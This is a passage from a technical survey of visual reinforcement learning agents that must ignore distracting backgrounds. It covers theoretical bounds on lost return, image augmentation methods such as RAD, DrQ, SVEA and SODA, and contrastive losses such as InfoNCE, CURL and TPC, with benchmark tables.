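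Exponential incremental stability, a condition from control theory, takes such corrections into account. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) say a system meets this condition if the effect of every past disturbance fades at least as fast as C·q^k after k steps, for some C ≥ 1 and some q below 1. If the trained agent and its environment together form such a system, a distractor that changes each action by at most L_π1 ρ can move the state by no more than C L_π1 ρ / (1 − q), however long the episode lasts. The lost return is then proportional to ρ, as in the original theorem, but with a larger constant.

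This argument requires the limit ρ to hold in every state that the distracted agent might reach. Experimenters usually measure the deviation only along paths that the agent takes without the distractor, as Lyu and colleagues did for six algorithms. The deviation could be small on those paths and large elsewhere. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this can matter in imitation learning, where a new policy copies an expert's actions. They construct a family of problems in which the environment and the expert are both stable, and a learner can closely match the expert in the states that the expert visits. For any smooth, deterministic learner, at least one problem in the family makes the error on deployment grow at least in proportion to 1.05^H over H steps, until it reaches a fixed ceiling. The result shows that small action errors on familiar paths do not guarantee a small loss, although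 it does not concern distractors.

Imitation theory also offers a way to correct the bound directly. Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, limit the difference in return between an expert and its imitator. The same result applies if the "expert" is the agent seeing plain images and the "imitator" is the agent seeing the distractor:

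lost return ≤ L_Q / (1 − γ) · (average policy deviation)

The average covers the states that the undistracted agent visits. L_Q replaces L_r2, which measures an action's effect on the immediate reward. L_Q measures the action's effect on the total reward from then on, assuming that the distractor remains, so the formula includes the later consequences that the fixed-path argument omits.

But L_Q may be infinite. The known guarantee that it is finite requires γL_p(1 + L_π) < 1, where L_p limits how strongly the dynamics respond to the state and action, and L_π limits how strongly the policy responds to the state. With L_t1 = L_t2 = L_p and L_π = L_π1 L_φ, this is the same condition as γν < 1. Maran and colleagues call this requirement "very demanding and often unrealistic". In their example, the reward is proportional to the state, and each step multiplies the state by 1.15 until it reaches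 1 or −1, so starting points just above and just below zero end up at opposite extremes. With γ = 0.75, the future return still changes smoothly between these starting points, but with γ = 0.9 its slope at zero is infinite.

Without further conditions, the loss can provably exceed any fixed multiple of the policy deviation. If the state and action spaces have finite size, a weaker guarantee limits the loss to a constant times the policy deviation raised to a power α. When the ratio −log γ / log(L_p(1 + L_π)) is less than 1, α must be below it. For γ = 0.99 and a growth factor L_p(1 + L_π) of 1.05, α must be below about 0.21, so making the policy deviation ten times smaller lowers the guaranteed limit by less than 40%.

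Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, bound the lost return without assuming smooth dynamics, so their theorem can handle foot contacts. They measure the policy's change by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two action distributions assign to any set of actions. For a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the theorem limits the lost return to 19,802 times the largest total variation. Because the maximum return is about 100, the bound is informative only when the total variation is below about 0.005. For a deterministic policy, the total variation jumps to 1 as soon as the action changes at all, which makes the bound uninformative.

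### Small deviation is sufficient but not necessary

Under the smoothness and stability conditions, a small ρ is enough to keep the loss small. Lyu and colleagues go further and call reducing the representation distance the most critical way to reduce the generalisation gap. In a remark on their theorem, they write that the gap "can only be small if the representation distance" is small, because ρ is "the only factor that one can control". This does not follow from an upper bound, because the actual loss may be zero even when the bound is 10.

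A large ρ does not lower the return if the policy ignores the coordinates that changed. The value of ρ also depends on the scale of the representation. If all the encoder's outputs become ten times larger and the policy's first layer divides its input by ten, the agent behaves exactly as before, but ρ is ten times larger and L_π1 is ten times smaller. Their product, which limits the policy deviation, is unchanged. Lyu and colleagues suggest policy deviation as the better measure for comparing algorithms.

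An encoder can also have a small ρ and still be sensitive to other changes in the image. Another theorem in the same paper replaces ρ with L_φ‖f(x) − x‖, the encoder's Lipschitz constant times the change in the pixels. The resulting bound is much too loose for background videos. The oracle encoder ignores the background, so its ρ is zero, but its L_φ must be above zero because it responds to the walker's legs. A video changes many pixels, so the bound on the loss can be large even though no loss occurs.

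A small ρ also does not guarantee a good return. A constant encoder has ρ = 0, and the theorem correctly predicts that a distractor will not reduce the agent's return, but that return is poor with or without the distractor. In a similar three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, an adversary that swaps the agent's observations reduces the optimal policy's return to zero but does not affect a policy that acts at random. The bound limits only the difference between training and test returns, so Lyu and colleagues also advise improving training performance.

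The designer can also control the policy's smoothness, L_π1, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. One method is spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix in the policy network by its largest singular value, the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) uses it to limit the network's overall Lipschitz constant. According to *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025), limiting the network's Lipschitz constant also limits the policy's, whether the policy is deterministic or random. L2C2, described in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026), instead adds a training penalty on the largest ratio of action change to state change among nearby states. It is meant to stop sensor noise from making a robot jitter.

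The policy can only be smoothed so far because it must still act differently in states that need different actions. Suppose two poses require actions that differ by 1, and their representations are 2 apart. A policy that acts correctly in both needs an L_π1 of at least 0.5. With ρ = 0.2, the upper bound on the policy deviation is then at least 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Shrinking all representations by a factor of ten reduces ρ to 0.02, but it also reduces the distance between the two poses to 0.2, so L_π1 must be at least 5 and the bound is still at least 0.1. To lower the bound, an encoder has to reduce ρ relative to the distance between the representations of states that need different actions.

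A large change in the Lipschitz constant can accompany a small change in performance. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, an estimate of the constant fell from 2.2 million for the least smooth policy to about 33,000 for the smoothest, but the gap between training and test returns fell only from 0.554 to 0.471. The training and test environments were the same, so this result does not measure resistance to distractors.

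### An information-theoretic route

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Learn Domain-Invariant Representations for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, start from information instead of distance. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Their starting point is the information bottleneck, the idea that a representation should carry as much information as possible about the desired output and as little as possible about the input. In reinforcement learning, they take the output to be the return and maximise

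I(representations; returns | actions) − β · I(representations; images)

where β sets the strength of the compression. The first term rewards sufficiency, which the distractor term of Lyu and colleagues leaves out. A constant encoder would do well on the second term but would lose all information about the return.

Wang, Wu and colleagues split the second term into I(representations; images | actions) and I(images; actions). The split is exact if the images reveal nothing about the actions beyond what the representations already reveal. They then replace each of the three resulting quantities with something that a network can optimise:

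- To keep information about the return, the critic learns to predict the observed sum of future rewards from the representation and action.
- To reduce dependence on the image, a second network learns to predict the next representation from the current representation and action, without seeing the next image.
- To reduce the dependence of actions on images, the method randomises pixels that seem irrelevant to the action.

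The derivation of the third component contains an error. Mutual information equals H(images) − H(images | actions), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Wang, Wu and colleagues drop H(images) and present −H(images | actions) as an upper limit on the mutual information. This limit holds only if H(images) is zero or negative, but the entropy of digital images, whose pixels take a finite number of values, is never negative. If H(images) is 10 bits and H(images | actions) is 8 bits, the mutual information is 2 bits, while the supposed upper limit is −8. The inequality therefore does not justify randomising irrelevant pixels, though doing so may still be useful.

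The link to generalisation is also looser than in the theorem of Lyu and colleagues. Wang, Wu and colleagues cite a result from supervised learning that limits the generalisation error to √(2σ²I/n), where σ² is the variance of the output, n is the number of samples and I is the information that a learned model contains about its training set. The result assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. They replace I with the information that a representation contains about an image, and test on backgrounds from a different distribution. They do not derive a limit on the return lost to a distractor.

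The MIIR algorithm chooses which pixels to randomise by comparing each one with an average over neighbouring pixels and other images in the batch. It keeps the pixels that deviate most and replaces the rest with parts of unrelated photographs. This suits training against a fixed background, where the moving body stands out, but a video playing during training could also produce large deviations. After training on plain scenes, MIIR averaged 784 over six DeepMind Control tasks on video-hard, compared with 647 for SGQN, which had the next-highest average. The comparison is between complete algorithms, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from the information-theoretic objective and how much from the altered images.

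## Training on altered images

Training in a plain scene gives the agent no evidence that it should ignore the background. Augmentation supplies that evidence by altering the images. The training program changes an image x that the agent has already seen into τ(x) and keeps the original action and reward. If the walker's pose is still visible, x and τ(x) show the same task state, so a stable encoder φ should give them the same vector. *DeGuV* (2025) writes this goal as z∗ = φ(x) = φ(τ(x)). To avoid collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same vector, the agent also needs a loss that preserves information about the task, usually the reinforcement learning loss.

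The agent acts on unaltered images, and SAC stores each transition (x, a, r, x′) unaltered. Images are altered only after a batch of transitions is sampled for an update. They can then be used in the critic's estimate for x, the target value for x′, the actor's training, or a separate loss for the encoder. The main augmentation methods differ in which of these use altered images.

### Random crops and shifts

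In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) introduced RAD, which alters the images in each batch and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. RAD applies the same alteration to every frame in a stack, because a different crop for each frame would make a motionless leg appear to jump. They compared six alterations on walker-walk, and the random crop, which cuts an 84-by-84 window from a 100-by-100 image, worked best by a large margin. After 500,000 steps in the plain scene, RAD averaged 918 on this task over ten seeds, compared with 42 for SAC without augmentation.

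A crop both moves the picture and removes its edges. When Laskin and colleagues tested these effects separately, moving the picture produced the benefit and hiding the edges did little. They also found that the encoder's last convolutional layer responded most strongly at the walker's forward knee without augmentation, but along the edges of the whole body with crops, which suggests that the representation contained more information about the pose.

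DrQ, the method in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, pads the image and shifts it by up to four pixels in each direction. The justification is that a valid alteration f, with random settings ν, does not change the value of any action: Q(x, a) = Q(f(x, ν), a). Mirroring the walker's image would break this rule, because forward motion would look like backward motion. When the rule holds, all altered copies of an image have the same true value, so DrQ averages over K copies in the target and M copies in the loss:

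y = r + γ · (1/K) Σ_k Q̄(φ(f(x′, ν′_k)), a′_k)

loss = (1/M) Σ_m ( Q(φ(f(x, ν_m)), a) − y )²

The policy produces each action a′_k from the k-th copy. The formulas omit SAC's exploration bonus. The standard setting is K = M = 2. With K = M = 1, DrQ differs from RAD only in the type of alteration and some settings.

Shifting the images also reduced overfitting in the training scene. The DrQ experiments compared five encoders ranging from 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. Agents with larger encoders earned lower returns when trained without shifts, but all five encoders performed about equally well with them.

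But cropping or shifting an image doesn't expose the encoder to new colours or backgrounds. On walker-walk with video-hard backgrounds, RAD scored only 56 and DrQ 104. Laskin and colleagues found a similar limit in CoinRun, a platform game. When they trained agents on half of the game's visual themes and tested them on the other half, random colour changes helped more than random crops.

### Stronger alterations and unstable targets

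Two stronger alterations became standard. Random convolution passes the image through a convolutional layer with newly drawn random weights, which changes colours and textures but keeps most shapes. Random overlay, which Hansen and Wang introduced, blends the image with an unrelated photograph ε:

τ(x) = 0.5x + 0.5ε

The images come from Places, a collection of 1.8 million scene photographs. The walker remains visible, but at half its usual contrast and with a photograph of a kitchen or forest, for example, showing through it.

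Feeding altered images to the whole algorithm can ruin training. On walker-walk, adding random convolution to RAD reduced its return in the training scene from 883 to 260. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* attributes this kind of failure to two problems.

One problem is that overlaying photographs on the next image can make the critic's target noisy. Suppose the next image x′ has a value of 50, but the critic estimates 30 under one overlay and 60 under another. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the target becomes 30.7 or 60.4 instead of 50.5. The critic learns from this error, and its new estimate enters the targets for earlier images. Averaging over more copies reduces the random variation but not any consistent error. In this example, the two targets average about 45.6, which is still below the correct 50.5.

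The other problem is over-regularisation. Learning values is hard even from clean images, and when the critic cannot fit the altered ones, its errors on them dominate its updates and make its estimates for clean images worse too.

The paper's method, SVEA, computes the target y from the clean next image and trains the critic on both versions of the current image:

loss = ½ ( Q(φ(x), a) − y )² + ½ ( Q(φ(τ(x)), a) − y )²

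The actor trains only on clean images. Here "clean" means without strong alterations, since SVEA still shifts every image by a few pixels.

Writing Q₁ and Q₂ for the critic's two estimates, the same loss equals

( (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − y )² + (Q₁ − Q₂)²/4

This form shows that SVEA moves the average estimate towards the target and penalises any difference between the two estimates. It does not directly penalise a difference between the vectors φ(x) and φ(τ(x)). If the critic assigns both vectors the same value, the second term is zero however far apart the vectors are.

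SVEA learned faster than DrQ in 27 of 30 combinations of task and alteration. DrQ could match SVEA's learning speed under random convolution by averaging over more copies, but this took about six times as long to run. The table shows how the parts of SVEA affected results on walker-walk, with random convolution as the alteration and five seeds per row.

| Images for the critic's estimate | Images for the target | Training return | Return on color-hard |
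|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | Altered | 560 | 569 |
| Altered | Clean | 596 | 569 |
| Clean and altered | Altered | 872 | 605 |
| Clean and altered | Clean (SVEA) | 833 | 760 |

On this task, mixing clean and altered images restored the training return, while a clean target alone barely helped, so the noisy target seems to have been the smaller obstacle to training. The clean target may have improved transfer, but the standard deviation across seeds on color-hard was about 145, nearly as large as the improvement.

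The benefit of strong augmentation also depends on the encoder's design. The same experiments replaced the convolutional encoder with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. On walker-walk, DrQ and SVEA then earned almost the same training return, 920 and 918, but on color-hard DrQ scored 94 and SVEA scored 877.

### Matching clean and altered representations

SODA, short for soft data augmentation, is Hansen and Wang's method. It keeps strongly altered images out of reinforcement learning altogether. The actor and critic train on clean images, and after every second reinforcement learning update, a separate loss trains the encoder to match the two versions of an image. The altered image passes through the encoder φ, a projection g that compresses the result to 100 numbers, and a predictor h. The clean image passes through slowly updated copies of the encoder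 and projection, φ̄ and ḡ:

u = h(g(φ(τ(x)))),  v = ḡ(φ̄(x))

loss = ‖ u/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖ ‖²

Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction, so the loss is 0 when u and v point the same way and 4 when they point in opposite directions. The loss changes φ, g and h but not the copies, which move 0.5% of the way towards the current networks at each SODA update. Hansen and Wang argue that this slow movement also makes collapse unstable.

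A low SODA loss does not guarantee a low representation deviation. The encoder outputs 14,112 numbers, and the projection may map two quite different outputs to nearly the same 100 numbers. The policy does not use this projection, so its input can still change with the background.

Hansen and Wang used walker-walk and walker-stand to test the effect of separating the two kinds of training, altering images with random convolution. Agents learned worst when only the reinforcement learning loss used altered images, better when both losses did, and best when only the SODA loss did.

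| Method | Critic's estimate | Critic's target | Actor | Separate encoder loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD, DrQ | Altered | Altered | Altered | None |
| SVEA | Clean and altered | Clean | Clean | None |
| SODA | Clean | Clean | Clean | Matches clean and altered images |

### Results from 2020 and 2021

The SODA and SVEA papers report the following returns on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. All agents trained for 500,000 frames in a plain scene, with five seeds per task. SODA and SVEA used overlays. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but papers on newer methods still compare against them.

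| Task | DrQ, video-easy | SODA, video-easy | SVEA, video-easy | DrQ, video-hard | SODA, video-hard | SVEA, video-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 682 | 768 | 819 | 104 | 381 | 377 |
| Walker-stand | 873 | 955 | 961 | 289 | 771 | 834 |
| Cartpole-swingup | 485 | 758 | 782 | 138 | 429 | 393 |
| Ball-in-cup-catch | 318 | 875 | 871 | 92 | 327 | 403 |
| Finger-spin | 533 | 695 | 808 | 71 | 302 | 335 |
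| Mean | 578 | 810 | 848 | 139 | 442 | 468 |

SVEA and SODA both scored far higher than DrQ but differed little from each other. On video-hard, SVEA scored higher on three tasks and SODA on two, and most of the differences were smaller than the variation between seeds. For example, SVEA's score of 403 on ball-in-cup-catch has a standard deviation of 174.

SODA and SVEA lost almost half their return between video-easy and video-hard. An overlay leaves the original floor and the walker's shadow visible at half strength in every training image, so the encoder can keep using them, but video-hard removes both. Hansen and Wang found that their baseline agents tended to rely on features such as shadows, and they suspect that this kind of overfitting explains the drop.

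### How much of the gain comes from the encoder

SODA is a better test of the encoder explanation because its actor and critic never train on strongly altered images. Hansen and Wang compared it with the same SAC agent trained only with crops. On video-easy, the mean score over the five tasks was 521 with crops alone and 810 with SODA. SODA's overlays could affect the agent only through the encoder, so the change in the encoder must have caused the improvement.

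An additional loss can also help the agent learn the task itself, so the improvement may not come entirely from stability. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a cube, SODA raised the return in the training scene from 14.5 to 21.3. With video backgrounds and random changes to the camera, lighting and textures, it raised the return from 0.9 to 13.9. The generalisation gap, which is the difference between the two returns, fell from 13.6 to 7.4, so SODA improved transfer as well as learning.

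Hansen and Wang obtained about three-quarters of SODA's gain on video-easy without a matching loss, by training the whole SAC agent directly on overlays. That agent averaged 743, which was 222 points above the agent with crops only. With random convolution, however, direct training reduced the mean to 277, while SODA raised it to 583. Keeping altered images out of the reinforcement learning therefore mattered much more for convolution than for overlays.

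SVEA provides less direct evidence because it trains both its critic and its encoder on altered images. With SAC, the trained agent chooses actions without the critic, and SVEA trains its actor only on clean images. The agent's resistance to new backgrounds therefore probably comes through the encoder, although the critic also shapes what the actor learns.

### Separating the task from its appearance

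Later methods explicitly divide the representation into a part for the task and a part for appearance. One of them, *Environment Agnostic Representation for Visual Reinforcement learning* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, ICCV 2023), applies different alterations to two consecutive images. A small network extracts "environment-agnostic" features from each image's representation, and the remainder becomes its "environment-specific" features. The policy receives only the environment-agnostic features.

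One loss makes the agnostic and specific features point in unrelated directions. Another adds the agnostic features of one image to the specific features of a second, and compares the sum with the representation of the first image under the second image's alteration. If the split is correct, the sum has the first image's pose and the second image's appearance.

These losses do not determine how information is split between the agnostic and specific features. An encoder could put nearly everything into the specific features and still have a small reconstruction error, because consecutive frames look almost the same. Choi and colleagues report that training with these losses alone is often unstable. They therefore add self-prediction, which predicts the next agnostic features from the current ones and the action. The complete agent has 2.55 million parameters, compared with 2.54 million for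 SAC.

*Learning Robust Representations via Bidirectional Transition for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) also uses prediction but does not split the representation. Its method, BiT, predicts the next clean representation from an altered current image, and the current clean representation from the next one. It also predicts the action between the two images, which helps prevent collapse. BiT's largest advantage on video-hard was on reacher-easy, where it scored 590 to SVEA's 236 over three seeds.

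Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, combine splitting and prediction in a method called T2RD. The encoder's output passes through a projection to 200 numbers, of which 100 form the task part μ and 100 the appearance part ε. Let μ′ be the task part of the altered image, z the full representation of the clean image, and μ_next the task part of the next clean image. The encoder's loss is

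‖μ′ − μ‖² + 100 ‖z − d(μ′, ε)‖² + 0.1 ‖P(μ′, a) − μ_next‖²

The first term makes the task part stable. The second trains a network d to rebuild the clean representation from the altered image's task part and the clean image's appearance part, which discourages the encoder from discarding information. The third trains a network P to predict the next task part from the current one and the action. The SAC agent receives only μ and trains on clean images.

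T2RD averaged 924 on color-hard, 900 on video-easy and 703 on video-hard over the same five tasks, with five seeds. Wang, Lin and colleagues list SVEA at 470 on video-hard instead of the original 468 because their figure for walker-walk is different. T2RD had the best score in nine of their 15 combinations of task and test, but SGQN had the best average on video-hard, at 748. SGQN uses saliency maps to train the agent to focus on relevant pixels.

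### Does the alteration have to resemble the test?

Overlays add pictures of scenes to the training images, and the video tests put moving scenes behind the walker. The agent may therefore score well on these tests because it was trained on similar images, not because its encoder ignores backgrounds in general.

Wang, Lin and colleagues trained T2RD with convolution alone, with overlays alone, and with a random choice between them for each batch. The table gives the mean return over finger-spin, cartpole-swingup and walker-stand.

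| Alteration in training | Color-hard | Video-easy | Video-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 925 | 634 | 284 |
| Overlay | 845 | 860 | 609 |
| Both | 935 | 928 | 818 |

Resemblance clearly matters, since convolution worked better on new colours and overlays worked much better on videos. But it does not explain the last row, where adding convolution to overlays raised the video-hard mean by more than 200 points, even though convolution does not imitate a video. On finger-spin, using convolution for only a tenth of the batches raised the score from 464 to 703. Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater variety. Hansen and Wang's earlier finding that SODA with overlays transferred well to random colours, which look nothing like blended photographs, also counts against resemblance as the only explanation.

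The choice of image alterations can matter more than the choice of loss. With the mixed alterations, SVEA's video-hard score rose from 335 to 650 on finger-spin and from 393 to 592 on cartpole-swingup. Both scores were higher than the 464 and 519 that T2RD reached with overlays alone. When both methods used the mixture, T2RD still did better, scoring 833 and 725. Comparing methods that use different alterations therefore cannot show which loss produces the better encoder.

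Park and colleagues reach a different conclusion with VIGOR, a method for agents that plan with a learned model. They apply small shifts to half of each batch, and shifts followed by overlays to the other half. The model must use images from both halves to predict representations of the next images, which are altered only by small shifts. Like SODA, VIGOR also has a loss that matches the two versions of each image, but it applies this loss directly to the encoder's output.

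Averaged over six DeepMind Control tasks and seven kinds of shift, VIGOR scored 778, compared with 726 for SVEA and 599 for TD-MPC2, the agent it extends. Applying strong alterations to the whole batch gave only 48% of VIGOR's performance. VIGOR still transferred well when Park and colleagues replaced overlays with other alterations, and they conclude that consistent representations matter more than the particular alteration. The T2RD results show that this conclusion does not hold for every method.

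### What augmentation can remove or miss

Augmentation can reduce sufficiency, because it teaches the encoder to ignore whatever the alterations change. Random convolution changes colours, so it would be a poor choice for a car that has to recognise a red traffic light. In the video game StarPilot, Laskin and colleagues found that agents trained on 100 levels scored 7.4 on new levels with random convolution and 18.0 without it. The agent may have needed the colours, or the altered images may have made learning too difficult. Wang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for T2RD in navigation tasks where the texture of the ground matters, since the method might treat texture as mere appearance.

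Overlays and random convolution leave the walker's outline in almost the same place, so they do not imitate a moved camera. Shifting the image by four pixels moves the whole picture but does not foreshorten the legs the way rotating the camera does.

SVEA's tests include moved cameras, but only in combination with other changes. In its cube-pushing task, SVEA succeeded 48% of the time under random camera positions, colours, lighting and backgrounds, compared with 26% for DrQ. This result does not show whether SVEA was more robust to the camera position or only to the other changes.

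*A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces an extended benchmark, DMC-GB2, that tests photometric changes (to colours and backgrounds) separately from geometric changes (to where things appear in the image). Earlier augmentation methods were not robust to the geometric changes. In SVEA, one possible reason is that the actor trains only on clean images, so it depends on the encoder to cancel out any change of position or angle.

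SVEA and VIGOR were also among the nine agents that lost reliable control when Park and colleagues rotated the camera. Training images that show the scene from new viewpoints would suit this shift better. *InfiNoVA* generates such images for robot manipulation. With the camera at random positions, it raised the average success rate over four tasks from 7.5% to 40.5%, recovering about 57% of the performance lost when the camera moved. VISTA, which also generates new viewpoints, left the success rate at 7.5%, so imitating the right kind of shift did not guarantee an improvement.

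## Contrastive learning

SODA pulls the representations of a clean image and its altered version together, and relies on other parts of training to prevent collapse. Contrastive learning also pushes apart the representations of images that do not match. Both effects matter for return in the analysis by Lyu and colleagues, where a smaller representation deviation lowers the upper bound on lost return, but helps only if states that need different actions stay far enough apart. Whether a contrastive loss makes an encoder stable depends on which images the designer treats as a match.

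### The InfoNCE loss

Most contrastive agents use InfoNCE, a loss from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It compares one image, the anchor, with several candidates. One candidate, the positive, matches the anchor, and the others, the negatives, do not. A score s measures how similar two representations are, for example by their dot product. The loss is

L = −log [ exp(s₊) / ( exp(s₊) + Σ_i exp(s_i) ) ]

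where s₊ is the positive's score and s_i is the score of negative i. The fraction is the probability that a classifier using these scores would pick the positive.

Suppose the anchor shows the walker in mid-stride in front of a beach, and the positive is a second view of the same moment. One negative shows nearly the same pose in front of a forest, and the other shows the walker on its back in front of a street. If the positive and the two negatives score 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The fraction is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. If the encoder collapses and gives every image the same vector, the scores are equal, the fraction falls to one third and the loss rises to 1.10.

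Minimising InfoNCE makes exp(s) proportional to the candidate's probability given the anchor, divided by its overall probability. A feature therefore lowers the loss only if the anchor shares it with the positive more often than with the negatives, regardless of whether it matters to the task. For example, if one image in ten shows a beach and the positive always has the anchor's background, recognising the beach multiplies the ratio by ten, but it doesn't help if all the negatives show the same beach.

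### Two crops of the same image

CURL (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) takes two random crops of the same stack of frames as the anchor and the positive, and uses crops of other stacks in the batch as negatives. The encoder φ turns the anchor into a vector q, and a slowly updated copy of φ turns the positive and each negative into a vector k. The score for each pair is qᵀWk, where W is a learned matrix. The contrastive loss and SAC's critic both train the encoder.

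Srinivas and colleagues tested CURL only in clean scenes, where it reached a return of 902 on walker-walk after 500,000 steps. RAD did about as well with crops alone, so this result does not show that the contrastive loss was necessary.

When a video plays behind the walker, both crops show the same video frames. Suppose the encoder in the earlier example could also record the background, adding 2 to the score when two backgrounds match and nothing when they differ. The table gives the resulting losses.

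| What the encoder records | Score of the positive | Score of the similar pose, forest | Score of the fallen walker, street | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Pose | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Background | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Pose and background | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.07 |

An encoder that records only the background gets a lower contrastive loss than one that records only the pose, because the three backgrounds are easier to tell apart than the poses. Recording both gives the lowest loss, so an encoder with enough capacity would do that, and its representation would be sufficient but unstable. An encoder with too little capacity could record the background instead of the pose. In CURL, the critic's loss counteracts this because predicting value requires the pose.

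*Robust Robotic Control from Pixels using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models* (Srivastava, Talbott and colleagues, 2021) tests CURL's published code on the Distracting Control Suite, with 60 training videos and 30 unseen test videos. After 500,000 steps, CURL scored 847 on finger-spin, not far below the 926 that Srinivas and colleagues report for the clean task. The gap from their clean-task scores was much larger on ball-in-cup-catch (220 versus 959) and reacher-easy (302 versus 929). The objects that matter in these two tasks take up few pixels, so they may contribute little to telling one image from another.

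### What augmentation leaves unchanged

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, give conditions under which a contrastive encoder keeps exactly the right information. They write an image as x = f(c, u). The content c is everything that the augmentation never changes, and the style u is everything that it may change. An altered image is then x̃ = f(c, ũ). Their theorem concerns an encoder whose output has as many numbers as c, each between 0 and 1, and which minimises

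E ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖² − H(φ(x))

The first term pulls the two versions together. The entropy H is largest when the representations spread evenly over the available space, so the second term prevents collapse. With many negatives, InfoNCE approximates this objective.

The theorem applies when the function f is smooth and invertible, every combination of content and style is possible, and every style variable has some chance of changing. Under these conditions, any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum satisfies φ(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h, so it keeps all of the content and none of the style.

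The proof first constructs an encoder that ignores u and spreads the values of c evenly, which reaches the lowest possible loss. Any other encoder with the same loss must therefore give x and x̃ identical vectors, so its output cannot depend on style. It must also spread its outputs evenly, and von Kügelgen and colleagues show that a smooth function of c can do this only if it is invertible. If c is the walker's task-relevant state, such an encoder achieves what Luo and colleagues call perfect denoising.

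But if the augmentation never changes the background, the background belongs to c, and the same theorem implies that the ideal encoder keeps it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this with rendered images of seven kinds of object, such as a teapot and a horse, under varying lights and background colours. They trained encoders with InfoNCE and tried to predict each property of the scene from the representation. For hue and position, the table gives R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no predictive power. For the kind of object, it gives accuracy, and guessing would score about 0.14.

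| Augmentation | Background hue | Object position | Kind of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large crops | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Small crops | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Colour distortion | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 0.02 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

With small crops as the only augmentation, the representation encoded the background's hue perfectly and contained nothing useful about the object's identity. Adding colour distortion reversed this. Training used no reinforcement learning loss, so the result isolates the effect of the contrastive loss and its augmentation. However, the background was a plain colour. Colour distortion leaves the moving shapes of a video intact, so removing those would require an alteration such as SODA's overlays.

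Contrastive training with crops alone removed the object's position from the representation. This is harmless for recognising a teapot, but a controller may need the cart's position on its rail. CURL's crops shift the image much less than the crops used in image recognition, and they shift the rail and cart together, so the cart's position relative to the rail doesn't change.

A representation that contains only content can still predict style if the two are related. In a synthetic test by von Kügelgen and colleagues, the R² for style was 0.07 when style varied independently and 0.80 when it depended on content. The walker's shadow likewise depends on its pose, so being able to predict the shadow from a representation doesn't prove that the encoder uses the shadow.

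### Predicting the next representation

An agent can take its positives from successive moments instead of altering images. If the background changes at random, the anchor and the positive no longer share it, but the walker's next pose still follows from its current pose and action.

Nguyen, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Predictive Coding For Model-Based Planning In Latent Space*, built an agent, TPC, on this idea. A recurrent network F, which carries a memory from step to step, predicts a probability distribution over the next representation from earlier representations and actions. The score is the logarithm of the probability density that F assigns to the actual next representation:

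s = log F( φ(x_t) | earlier representations and actions )

TPC creates negatives by replacing the true past with pasts from unrelated episodes. The agent then learns its policy on sequences that F generates. A second loss makes F's predictions accurate, but it also encourages collapse, because a constant representation is easy to predict. A third loss keeps the representations spread out by contrasting each image with others at the same moment, and training became unstable without it.

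Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the representation also predicts the reward exactly, the information an ideal TPC encoder discards could not improve the return. This information can't be predicted from the past and doesn't help to predict the future. The encoder may still keep irrelevant information if it is predictable, since the loss does not penalise keeping it.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the principle by using a new random background at every step. TPC learned the task, but Dreamer, which learns its model by reconstructing images, did not. The researchers then trained separate networks to redraw the images from each agent's representations. The networks using TPC's representations redrew the body accurately but not the background, while those using Dreamer's redrew most of the scene but not the body.

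A natural video is less favourable to the method. If the video advances by one frame per step, as in the model of Luo and colleagues, its next frame is perfectly predictable, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the encoder to drop the video. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that real videos contain much that is unpredictable, or at least too hard for their network to predict.

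With unseen natural videos as backgrounds, TPC clearly beat the other agents on two of six tasks and roughly matched CVRL, another contrastive agent, on two more. No agent learned the remaining two within a million steps. Part of TPC's success may come from reward prediction, whose weight Nguyen and colleagues raised from 1 to 100 or 1,000, depending on the task, for the video tests. They did the same for Dreamer, which still failed, but left CVRL's settings unchanged, so the comparison with CVRL doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive loss. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) groups temporal predictive coding with methods that shape the representation through reward prediction, and TPC uses both a contrastive loss and reward prediction.

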